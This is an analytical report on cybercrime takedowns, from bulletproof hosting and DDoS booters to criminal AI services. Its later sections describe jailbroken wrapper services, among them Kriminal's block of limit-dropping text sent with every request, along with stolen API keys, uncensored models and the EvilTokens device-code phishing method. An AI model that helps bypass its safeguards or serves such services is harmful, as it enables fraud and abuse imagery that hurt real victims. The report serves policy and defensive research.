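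The same figures show the limits of this chokepoint. Only about 5% of the direct payments to Virtualine came from ransomware gangs, while nearly 44% came from a Russian drug market, so Virtualine could stay in business without any ransomware customers. Since more than four-fifths of the criminal money went to other hosts, the gangs also had plenty of alternatives.

It is also unclear how much Virtualine lost. The US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) mentions the seizure of one domain. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported in *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) that Virtualine lost most of its servers too. But the Justice Department wrote that Virtualine was hosting an abusive website "to this day", which implies that at least some of its servers still worked.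 TRM Labs likewise warned that seizing a domain does not prove that the operator has stopped.

Virtualine had sold protection from police action under a plan it advertised in March 2026. After an official request, it would move the customer to another shell company and switch the server back on. Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, a security company's blog post, found no evidence by 3 November that Virtualine had restored any customer after the seizure. Wes also points out that customers with their own backups can rebuild at another host, so they could survive Virtualine's failure.

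Earlier actions against hosts support this. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025 for supporting LockBit, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week. LockBit relaunched seven months later. In November 2025 the three governments sanctioned Media Land, which they also linked to LockBit, and in the next quarter LockBit was among the four most active gangs. After the EU sanctioned another host, Stark Industries, a different company took over its infrastructure, and Dutch police had to seize 800 servers in May 2026. Intel 471 found that customers of disrupted hosts had moved to newer ones run by former resellers, who presumably already had the contacts and some of the equipment.

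One server supplier does seem to have suffered lasting damage. RedVDS rented out cheap virtual computers, and Microsoft and police seized its infrastructure in January 2026. Microsoft's *Defending the gates*, published within months of the seizure, reports that RedVDS lost more than 95% of its infrastructure. But RedVDS's customers were mainly fraudsters, and they could rent elsewhere.

Microsoft writes that when it disrupts widely used tools, attackers often move to alternatives such as Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that could get around multi-factor authentication. Microsoft counts this switching as a success because it "prevents any single service from remaining dominant". Yet Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025, a dominant share. Removing some competitors can send their customers to the one that remains. It can also give police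 a larger target, and in early 2026 Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of Tycoon 2FA's domains.

| Supplier | Date and target of the action | Recovery | Effect on ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | early 2021, control servers | within the year | reduction claimed, no figure |
| Qakbot | August 2023, botnet | unclear | Black Basta listing victims at its usual rate within four months |
| Lumma | May 2025, about 2,300 domains | Microsoft still removing new addresses | hidden by RansomHub's closure |
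| Fox Tempest | May 2026, online infrastructure | unclear | unclear |
| StealC | June 2026, over 200 servers (with Amadey); November 2026, 102 servers | under five months after June | unclear |
| Virtualine | October 2026, one confirmed domain | may never have stopped | too early |
| Gootloader | November 2026, 14 servers and 218 domains | too early | too early |

### The best-measured takedowns

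Researchers have much better data on another market, DDoS-for-hire. A DDoS attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as "booters" sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disrupt a game or a school exam. Like ransomware's suppliers, booters rent a service to many customers and run it on replaceable servers. Smaller booters resell attacks from larger ones by forwarding their customers' orders, and ten large booters received 97% of the orders that researchers recorded after the takedowns.

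In December 2022 the FBI, with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 13 more. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) recorded visits to the seized domains and compared four separate sources of data on attacks. Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare the operation and so had a reason to hope it had worked, which makes their mostly negative findings more credible.

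The December takedown did lasting damage to individual booter businesses. Of the 48 booters seized, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. Most of these took an almost identical web address, but the new sites received 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. The other 23 booters never returned. One of their operators offered the source code for sale, and another advertised for programming work.

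Attacks fell by 20–40% worldwide but returned to their earlier level within about six weeks. Part of the fall may have been seasonal, because the seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often dip. Vu and colleagues used a regression model that allows for trends and seasons. A coefficient *b* in this model means that attacks changed by a factor of e^b, so their coefficient of −0.499 for the first wave in one dataset is a fall of 39% (e^−0.499 ≈ 0.61). The table converts their results in this way and includes Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

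| Data on attacks | December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures | May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy servers) | −39% | −37% | +27% (not significant) |
| AmpPot (decoy servers) | −43% | +24% (not significant) | −33% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT (attacks using the UDP protocol, typical of booters) | −16% | −18% | +3% (not significant) |
| Booters' own published counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

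In two of the four datasets, a Christmas without a takedown produced about as large a fall. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit that combines the effects of the police operation and the holiday. They also chose the effect's start and end dates partly by testing which fitted best, which tends to make an effect look larger. But all four datasets show a significant fall in December 2022, and only two show one a year earlier, so the seizures probably had some effect.

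Attacks recovered even though the returning booters had lost most of their traffic. Two booters, which accounted for over half of all the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. New, smaller booters filled much of the gap, as other gangs did after RansomHub closed.

The May 2023 wave had no significant effect on attacks in any dataset. All 11 of the booters it hit returned, nine of them for the second time. They took a median of 42 hours to return, longer than the first group, but once operators had bought a new domain, they had the site running in a median of two hours, compared with eight in December. Operators had also begun to move away from American companies. In the first wave, 88% of the seized domains were registered in the United States, compared with 69% in the second.

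Seizing more booter domains does not necessarily reduce attacks for longer. Police seized 15 domains in December 2018, less than a quarter of the number they seized in 2022 and 2023, and attacks recovered within a few weeks, as they did after the later seizures. The main difference was that one large booter absorbed much of the lost business after the 2018 seizures, which did not happen after those in 2022.

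### Similar decay in botnets

Studies of botnet takedowns have found effects that lasted about as long. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Edwards and others that modelled spam from individual internet providers after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but the effects lasted longer when police seized equipment.

Ife and colleagues followed three malware networks for a year, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. Police acted against the three in different ways. For Dridex, a program that steals banking passwords, they redirected traffic from its control servers to police servers for 60 days. Dridex's delivery network grew during that time and kept growing until the end of February 2016. The operators may have been retaliating or moving to new servers. Or the police may have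 redirected the wrong servers, since Dridex could have used separate ones to infect new victims.

Police combined the same technique with seizures against Dorkbot, which spread partly through USB drives. Its network activity dropped sharply but briefly, and downloads hardly changed. The third network, Upatre, delivered malware for a group whose members Russian police arrested in Moscow in November 2015. Its activity fell for several weeks. The following April, it began using many new, mostly Russian web addresses and a wider range of other malware to spread.

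Upatre's fall after the arrests and the longer effect of seizures suggest that police do more damage when they take away something the operators cannot replace, for example by seizing equipment or arresting people. But three cases are too few to establish this, and Dorkbot recovered quickly despite the seizures.

### What repetition would add

A temporary cut in attacks is worth less over a year than the headline figure suggests. Suppose a takedown reduces attacks by 30% at first and the effect fades evenly to zero over six weeks. The average reduction over that time is 15%, so the number of attacks avoided is

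½ × 0.30 × 6 = 0.9 weeks' worth,

or 1.7% of a year's total. If attacks stayed 30% lower for the whole six weeks and then recovered at once, the figure would double to 3.5%. It would be smaller if criminals only postponed some attacks. One of the datasets hints at this, because attacks rose above their earlier level once they recovered.

Even a 1.7% reduction can be worthwhile. If ransomware responded in the same way, about 140 of the nearly 8,000 victims that gangs claimed in 2025 would have been spared. But nobody could see so small a change in annual figures, which helps explain why researchers struggle to find the effects of supplier takedowns on ransomware.

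When an action's effect doesn't last long, the obvious response is to act often, as Meurs and colleagues recommend doing against gangs. The next table shows how much repeated waves would add in a year, both if every wave worked as well as the first and if each had half the effect of the one before.

| Waves in a year | Attacks avoided, equal effects | Attacks avoided, effect halves each time |
|---|---|---|
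| 1 | 0.9 weeks (1.7%) | 0.9 weeks (1.7%) |
| 2 | 1.8 weeks (3.5%) | 1.4 weeks (2.6%) |
| 4 | 3.6 weeks (7%) | 1.7 weeks (3.2%) |
| 8 | 7.2 weeks (14%) | 1.8 weeks (3.4%) |

Eight equally effective waves would prevent about a seventh of the year's attacks. If each wave were half as effective as the one before, the total prevented could never exceed 1.8 weeks' worth of attacks, and four waves would prevent nearly that many.

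The booters' quick return in May 2023 suggests that takedowns have less effect when repeated. The first wave had driven out the least committed operators, and those who remained had learned to keep spare addresses and use companies outside the reach of American courts. Their remaining customers were the most loyal. But the two waves are not directly comparable, because the second was about a quarter of the size, came in spring and mostly hit booters that had survived the first. A second wave that had also reached the two largest booters might have done more.

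Repeated takedowns might also have effects that don't show up in attack counts. Vu and colleagues found that weekly messages in the seized booters' chat channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over the two months after the first wave, and that forum users were more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier. These changes could build up over several waves even while the number of attacks recovers.

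Companies can now repeat some actions almost continuously. When Microsoft's investigators worked out how the Necurs botnet generated new web addresses, they blocked more than six million of them in advance. In several later cases, a court-appointed monitor has let Microsoft seize new addresses without filing a new lawsuit. Continuous removal gives operators no quiet period to rebuild, so the six-week decay may not apply. Microsoft has good data on whether Lumma's infections stayed low under this pressure, and those data would be the best available test if the company published them.

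### Warning the buyers

The cheapest intervention in the booter market lasted the longest. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that using one is a crime. Vu and colleagues describe earlier research which found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

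The comparison with other countries makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. However, the researchers could locate only the victims, not the attackers, so they had to assume that British buyers mostly attack British targets. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

The agency tried a more deceptive version alongside the 2022 seizures. It set up fake booter sites, let people register and then told them they had been dealing with the police. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months. On their best day, they drew about a third as many visits as the seized and returning booters combined. Interest collapsed within about a week, but the agency mainly wanted customers to suspect that any new site might be run by the police.

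Adverts worked because many booter customers are young, find the sites through search engines and wrongly believe that using them is legal. Ransomware affiliates know they are committing crimes and find their suppliers on closed forums or through people they already trust. The closest equivalent to these adverts was the personal message police left for each LockBit affiliate, which reached people only after they had joined.

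## How is AI for criminal use bought and sold?

Most criminals who use AI rely on the same models as everyone else. Some open ordinary accounts, some buy stolen ones, and some pay for a wrapper service, which resells access to someone else's model under its own name, often with the safeguards bypassed. Few sellers, if any, have trained their own models, so the trade depends on legitimate companies at nearly every step.

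Together these make up the AI misuse supply chain, through which people obtain AI for harmful use. The options for disrupting it depend first on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every prompt and can close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and its developer cannot monitor its use or recall it.

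| Layer | Who can see misuse | What they can do | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | the provider | refuse requests, close accounts | users open new accounts |
| Open-weight models | nobody, once a copy runs privately | developers can hold back later versions | old copies keep working |
| Accounts and keys | the provider, and the owner who gets the bill | cancel them | thieves collect more |
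| Versions without safeguards | sites that host models for download | delete them | other sites have copies |
| Wrapper services | the seller, and in part the model provider and web host | close the seller's accounts | the seller changes supplier |
| Advertising | forums, Telegram, search engines | remove adverts | sellers use several channels |
| Payment | the payment company, which sees sums but not purchases | refuse the seller | sellers can try another company |

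### Stolen and resold access

The cheapest product is access to a mainstream model. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, says that stolen and jailbroken services make up most of what dark-web sellers offer, and that stolen ChatGPT accounts start at 10 cents (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). Other sellers exploit free trials and resell the credits, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026). Google Cloud describes software that automatically registers accounts, switches to new ones as trials run out, and hides who is using them.

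Heavier users want API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum seller who offered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Thieves collect many such keys from poorly secured open-source tools, according to Google Cloud. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports one user's claim that a stolen Google key ran up $82,314 in charges in two days, when the usual bill was $180 a month. A stolen key also helps hide the thief, because the requests appear to come from an established customer. If the provider closes the account, it punishes the victim.

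Some sellers also cheat buyers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, reports a marked rise in scams in 2026, generally fake offers of access to Claude. Some forums arbitrate disputes between buyers and sellers. The seller of a tool called Apex AI has faced several complaints there, all apparently settled, and is still in business.

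### Models without safeguards

Buyers who don't want a provider watching them can use an "uncensored" open-weight model, which seldom refuses requests. Developers make these by retraining an ordinary model or by editing out its tendency to refuse. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, by tracing which models and training datasets derived from which. In tests, a sample of these complied with 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

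The 11,598 models are less varied than the count suggests, though a seller needs only one good model. Three-quarters are compressed copies of others, which lets them run on cheaper computers. Some never had safeguards to remove, such as Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with nearly 20 million downloads, most of them presumably for legitimate uses.

Hugging Face had labelled only 17% of the 11,598 models as unsuitable for some audiences, and it relied on users to report models that broke its rules. Deleting the rest would not remove them all from circulation, because a third were also available on other sites.

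Lin and colleagues then traced the models into services that anyone can find through directories of AI tools. They could identify the underlying models of 65 web applications that advertised uncensored chat, and 52 of these used at least one uncensored model. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered erotic role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Erotic role-play with a chatbot is often legal, so calling the whole group "criminal services" would be an overstatement.

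Some of these services are plainly harmful. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, reportedly offered prompts involving child sexual abuse. After it began removing those prompts, users found ways around its rules. It also renamed two open-weight models, which hid their origin. It had over 14,000 active users, but researchers found only 183 who mentioned paying, so that is the minimum number of paying customers.

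Almost half of the 52 services used a model whose licence forbids commercial use. The model's developer could therefore have a legal claim against the seller without proving any other wrongdoing.

On three crime forums, Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings that named one of the uncensored models they had identified. The real number is probably higher, because many sellers hide which model they use. In twelve of the 32, experienced users were explaining how to run an equivalent of a paid service at home for free, rather than advertising one. A wrapper service therefore competes with free software, which limits what it can charge and gives its customers an alternative if it closes.

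### Whose model is it?

Sellers like to claim that they built their own AI. When researchers have been able to check, they have usually found somebody else's.

| Service | Monthly price | Seller's claim | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal.ai | free to $99 | not a jailbreak of another company's model | mainly Grok |
| Xanthorox | $300 | own models on own servers | Gemini and other commercial products |
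| Luciferus | $35 to $75 on a forum, $22 to $47 on its website | own model | possibly Alibaba's open-weight Qwen |
| Muah.AI | $19.99 to $99.99 | in-house names for its models | open-weight models, with GPT-4 and others on dearer plans |
| MessiahGPT | from $8, after 50 free queries | unrestricted platform | unknown |

Kriminal.ai is the best-documented example. In August 2026, researchers at ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes, reported finding a list of its suppliers in the code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). xAI's Grok answers most requests, and models from Mistral and Meta handle some specialised tasks. The site also offers Claude, though it is unclear how the seller gets access. Google Cloud hosts the site, and NowPayments takes cryptocurrency without checking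 customers' identity.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market, but the seller's figures suggest a tiny business. The home page claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At the pay-as-you-go price of ten cents each, those messages would have brought in about $1,840. Subscriptions may bring in more, but the seller has an incentive to inflate the user and message counts.

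ThreatDown's researchers consider Kriminal resilient because each supplier sees only part of the operation. The hosting company doesn't know what the traffic is for, and the payment company doesn't know what customers are buying. This argument is less convincing for xAI, which receives the questions themselves. Kriminal also attaches the same block of text to every request, telling the model to drop its limits, and a provider could search for that text. The seller could then reword it or move customers to one of its other models, so the provider would have to keep searching after closing the first account.

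Xanthorox's developer insisted that it did not depend on any outside company, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox ran partly on Gemini, which meant that customers paying $300 a month for privacy had been sending prompts to Google. Google closed the accounts involved.

WormGPT, which became famous in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. Its creator shut it down that August, and copycats have used the name since, according to Rapid7. Versions on sale in 2025 adapted Grok and Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*.

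Luciferus, advertised on the Exploit forum in August 2026, may be harder to cut off. Sophos analysts think, with low confidence, that it uses Qwen (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). If they are right, the seller did not build the model but may run its own copy, in which case no provider could close the account or repair the safeguards. The cheapest plan produced code when the analysts asked for simple malware, but they did not test it.

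In 2023, a study that Hughes and colleagues cite found that only eight models were behind 212 criminal AI services. This concentration suggests that models could be a chokepoint, but the study predates many of today's open-weight models.

### Fake nude images

The makers of fake nude images also sell finished images. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 forum advert offering them at $1 each or $75 for 90. They argue that such services could charge because safeguards on mainstream models made the images hard for an ordinary person to produce. If so, the price roughly measures how well safeguards work, and it should fall when a mainstream product makes the images easy to create.

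In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people. *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI* (Puri, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX and affiliated companies, alleging that Grok also produced child sexual abuse material. Grok is a hosted model, so in principle its provider could help identify offenders. Yet *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that police have struggled to identify suspects in several cases and that victims say requests to X went unanswered. Some of the users were anonymous or overseas.

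Some offenders don't need a seller or a mainstream product. Another study that Hughes and colleagues cite found that communities sharing child sexual abuse material retrain open-weight models themselves.

### Adverts, payments and buyers

Sellers advertise on crime forums and Telegram, but some services, such as Kriminal, appear in Google's search results. MessiahGPT has a forum advert, a website and a Telegram group, and takes cryptocurrency without identity checks, according to Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8* (2026). DIG AI, which researchers identified in 2025, operates on the dark web, according to Underhill's *DIG AI* (2026).

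On Telegram, automated accounts take orders, answer questions and deliver the product. Kaiser points out that the sales channels back each other up, so a seller whose website disappears can carry on through Telegram, and one who loses a Telegram channel still has a forum thread. But if a wrapper depends on one model provider and that provider closes the account, all its customers lose service, whichever channel they use.

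In the forum threads that Hughes and colleagues read, people asked for free access to criminal chatbots far more than they discussed using them. Fraudsters are probably more willing to pay. Kaiser described an AI call centre for sale that works in 25 languages and adds background office noise, and a tool for defeating identity checks whose seller claims a 92% success rate. Sophos researchers found adverts for voice bots with positive reviews, but could not confirm what the bots do. They also saw more criminals in 2026 trying to hire specialists to use AI for them, which suggests that access is not enough without skill.

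### How much does it help?

Hughes and colleagues carried out the largest study of this question. From an archive of more than 100 million forum posts, they took 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and matched a list of AI-related words. The list included "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads had little to do with AI. The researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. They chose some at random, some by topic, and most by using a language model to find discussions of AI-assisted coding.

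There were few signs that criminal chatbots had taught beginners to hack. Users complained that they couldn't use the code the tools produced unless they already knew how to correct it. People with programming skills saved time, mostly on ordinary software. AI made more difference to businesses that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even there, sellers had to do a lot of editing by hand.

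Safeguards seemed to hinder forum members, who by late 2024 were struggling to find ways round them that lasted longer than a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which they found slower and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. They conclude that safeguards add enough trouble and cost to hold back large-scale misuse, though not enough to stop a determined attacker.

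Because the models have improved greatly since the main sample ended, Hughes and colleagues drew a second sample running to July 2026. By then, criminals had widely adopted Claude for general programming, but beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and several people who had finished a project could not make money from it. They still found no evidence of major disruption in hacking.

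The second sample is weaker evidence than the first. A language model had selected 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read. The researchers had warned that the model's picks for the earlier period would be "wholly misleading" if taken alone, because they over-represented coding discussions. That bias should have made successes in coding easier to find, so the lack of them is still informative. But the sample may miss changes in fraud, where AI already mattered more.

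Other evidence from 2026 points to larger effects. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* is based on chat logs that criminals left behind when using AI coding tools. Some novices produced working malware. One person with little understanding of programming got the basics of a DDoS tool before the model began to refuse. Skill still made a large difference. Another person had AI build an entire bulk-email system, but its messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The most skilled users built tools that surprised the researchers.

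The Talos researchers also found that safeguards gave little protection, which appears to contradict Hughes and colleagues. The two groups may have studied people attempting different things. Forum members mostly wanted a method that removes all of a model's limits, and providers can find and block a method that many people share. The people in the Talos records wanted help with one project at a time, and a model often cannot tell a criminal project from a legitimate one. If this explains the difference, safeguards would hurt wrapper services more than individuals working alone, because wrapper services need a method that works for every customer.

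Unskilled attackers may also need less help than before. Researchers at OALABS described an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 only vague instructions and still broke into systems, according to Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot*. The outlet argues that a newer open-weight model could do the same work on the attacker's own computer. If so, one of Hughes and colleagues' main findings is going out of date, because safeguards on hosted models hold criminals back only while models without safeguards are much worse.

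Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account of this on the forums up to the end of 2025. Google may have stopped the attack before it began, so the case is evidence that attackers have this ability, but not that they have caused harm with it.

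### A boom in what?

Kaiser's team counted posts mentioning AI tools across 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five criminal markets. The number rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. The count measures posts, not sales. Advertising on Telegram costs almost nothing, and a few sellers who post automatically could account for many of the messages.

The academic data also suggest a surge in discussion. Hughes and colleagues' second sample contains about 77,000 more threads than their first but covers only seven more months. If they collected both samples in the same way, matching threads appeared about four times as often as before. So the academics and the security firms may agree that interest has risen sharply, and disagree mainly about whether buyers get much for their money.

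Security firms have an interest in alarming potential customers. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal ends by inviting readers to download a report under the words "You have six months to prepare." But not every firm exaggerates. Sophos researchers stressed that many forum members doubt AI's value and that few of the sellers' claims have been confirmed, and ThreatDown's main finding was that a supposedly new criminal AI was not a new criminal AI at all.

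Hughes and colleagues have less to gain commercially, but they set out to challenge what they regard as hype. They study public forums, which may be losing members to Telegram and Discord, and they acknowledge that they see little of closed or professional groups. The ransomware affiliates whose AI chats SOCRadar found, for instance, had no need to discuss their use of AI in public. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

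AI companies have the best view of how hosted models are used, but they want to look vigilant without making their products look dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was an illicit attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. Criminals may not have needed the best models, the safeguards on those models may have worked better, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. The company says it chose its examples because they were notable, so they cannot show how common misuse is. To show that, providers would have to publish how many accounts they close for criminal use each month and how many of those belonged to resellers.

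## What have the first actions against sellers of misused AI achieved?

The first actions against sellers of misused AI have closed websites and accounts and led to two arrests in Britain, but no public data show that any of them reduced harm. The best documented is the September 2026 operation against EvilTokens, a phishing service that used AI to work out whom its customers should defraud. EvilTokens has not obviously returned, but two months later criminals were using the same technique against hundreds of organisations.

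### EvilTokens

EvilTokens gave its customers access to other people's Microsoft 365 email accounts. According to Microsoft figures reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), the service launched in February 2026 and was linked to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, mostly in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, India and France.

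EvilTokens exploited a sign-in method designed for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as televisions, printers and meeting-room equipment. The device shows a short code, and its owner approves the sign-in by entering the code on a Microsoft web page. EvilTokens requested a code for the criminal's own session and showed it to the victim, usually on a page that promised a shared document or an invoice. A victim who entered the code on Microsoft's genuine site signed the criminal in to the victim's account, and changing the password afterwards did not necessarily end the criminal's access.

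EvilTokens used AI mostly after the break-in. An assistant summarised and translated the stolen mail, found conversations about payments, identified the people who could move money and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft says this used to take criminals days or weeks, and that EvilTokens did it in minutes. The code trick needs no AI, so a kit that lost access to its AI model could still break into inboxes, but its customers would have to read the mail themselves.

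The operator, whom Microsoft calls Storm-2992, sold the kit through an automated shop on Telegram, offered video tutorials and paid for referrals in cryptocurrency, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). Reported prices differ. Greig and IntelFusions give $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) gives $600 to $1,500. A Coinbase investigator quoted in Roberts' *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (2026) put the price at $100 to $300 a month.

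The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million that the operators received from more than 700 addresses between October 2025 and June 2026, or roughly $1,570 per address. If each address belonged to one customer who paid the higher price, most of them paid the joining fee and little else. Some may have found the kit less profitable than advertised, like the LockBit recruits who never collected a ransom. The earliest payments came four months before the launch date Microsoft gives, so some of the money was probably for an earlier version or a different product.

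### Which parts of the business were hit?

Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that shares security information among healthcare organisations, sued in a US federal court and got permission to seize EvilTokens' infrastructure. Microsoft had reported the operators to London's Metropolitan Police in August. On 11 September officers arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, then released them on bail. Microsoft announced the operation on 22 September. It was the company's 40th court-authorised disruption, and the first against what it called an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service".

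| Layer | Reported action |
|---|---|
| AI models | OpenAI helped; Microsoft would not name the other AI platforms involved |
| Websites | Microsoft seized 50 sites and had about 150 more domains disabled (Roberts says more than 175) |
| Cloud services | Cloudflare helped |
| Payments | Coinbase traced the money; no freeze reported |
| Advertising on Telegram | none reported |
| People | two arrests; Microsoft believes others may have helped run the service |
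| Device-code sign-in | still available |

The arrests and the loss of the websites probably mattered more than anything done about the AI. EvilTokens used several models, so it could have continued without one of them. It also ran on ordinary cloud services, where a successor could open new accounts. An earlier technical report from Microsoft described criminals using Railway, a company that hosts software, to start thousands of short-lived servers, and sending victims through pages on Vercel, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud.

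The operation may also have prevented some harm that nobody can measure. According to Coinbase, the operators were working on tools to attack Gmail accounts and Okta, a service that many companies use to manage staff logins.

Every kit of this type, including any successor, has to get its codes from Microsoft and send victims to Microsoft's page, so device-code sign-in is a better chokepoint than any seller's website. Microsoft recommends that organisations block it wherever they can. Blocking it everywhere would cut off the meeting-room equipment and printers that need it, but most office workers never use it. A block would also work against kits that investigators have not discovered.

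### The trade after September

Reports from the ten weeks after the takedown describe other kits, not a revived EvilTokens. The largest seems to be a descendant of Kali365, which the FBI named in a public warning on 21 May 2026. Kali365 sold for about $250 a month to hundreds of customers. In ThreatRoundup's *Kali365 Never Died* (2026), the researcher Newton Paul found that the operator had started moving to new brand names two weeks before the warning, and that panels already sold to resellers kept working under the old name.

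On 16 September, five days after the London arrests, a version called Nova split off from the resellers' software. It shares 83% of its code with the last Kali365 build, and the two were deployed 83 minutes apart. By late November Paul counted 147 Nova panels online, and Nova was the phishing panel he saw most often. Like EvilTokens, it offers AI-written emails. Some of its growth may have come from customers who had lost EvilTokens, but the resellers already had a working product, and nobody has shown that any customers switched.

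Nova would be harder to seize than EvilTokens because each customer seems to run a separate panel. Arresting the developer would leave the existing panels online. However, 182 of the 186 panel addresses Paul has seen since 11 October were on Tencent Cloud, run by a large Chinese technology company. Tencent could remove nearly all of them at once, but users can redeploy the kit within hours, so it would probably soon reappear at another host.

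Another rival, MadApe, was already running before the EvilTokens takedown. *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Group-IB first saw the kit's control panel on 19 August. MadApe uses the same code trick, and its emails come in at least nine languages. A buyer who lost EvilTokens in September therefore had at least two similar products available.

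The security company Huntress has the best figures for victims after the takedown. In November it found a campaign that used device codes to take over 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). Huntress could not tie the campaign to a known group. The attackers registered 468 fake devices to the accounts, which let them keep access after a password reset. The campaign was about a fifth the size of EvilTokens' monthly average of about 1,600 compromised inboxes. But Huntress can count only what it detects, and it did not count the victims of Nova or MadApe separately, so the total for November could be below EvilTokens' old level or well above it.

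Figures from before the takedown are also a poor baseline. Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) reported more than seven million device-code attacks in the four weeks to late April. Most of these must have failed, since Microsoft linked EvilTokens to only about 12,000 inboxes in its whole history. SC Media reported a 1,380% rise for EvilTokens in early 2026 compared with the year before, but the service did not exist the year before, so the figure probably describes device-code phishing in general.

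EvilTokens may have gained from earlier takedowns. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit*, a dated list of the company's actions, includes the September 2025 seizure of 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, another service for stealing Microsoft accounts. EvilTokens' operators began receiving money the following month. Microsoft acted against Tycoon 2FA in early March 2026, and Barracuda reported the surge in April. These dates are consistent with customers moving to EvilTokens from the disrupted services, but they don't prove it, because device-code phishing was attractive anyway as a way round multi-factor authentication.

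The companies involved could test for displacement directly. Coinbase and its partners know the 700 addresses that paid EvilTokens and could check whether those addresses now pay Nova or MadApe. Microsoft issues every device code, so it could publish the number of fraudulent device-code sign-ins it detects each week. It published a similar figure after acting against Storm-1152, which sold fake accounts. Microsoft says it tracks how criminals rebuild after its operations, so it may already know whether displacement has occurred.

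### Storm-2139

Microsoft's first case against resellers of AI access was about images, not fraud. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of stealing its customers' API keys and using them to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. Masada announced the case in January 2025 in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* and said the defendants had built tools designed to get around the safeguards of AI services, including Microsoft's. Microsoft later called the network Storm-2139.

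The network harmed the customers whose keys and tokens it stole, and the women, celebrities, children and members of minority groups who appeared in abusive images, according to slides published by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The slides also show that the network divided its work much as a ransomware gang does, with some members creating or contributing to the software that passed requests to the model.

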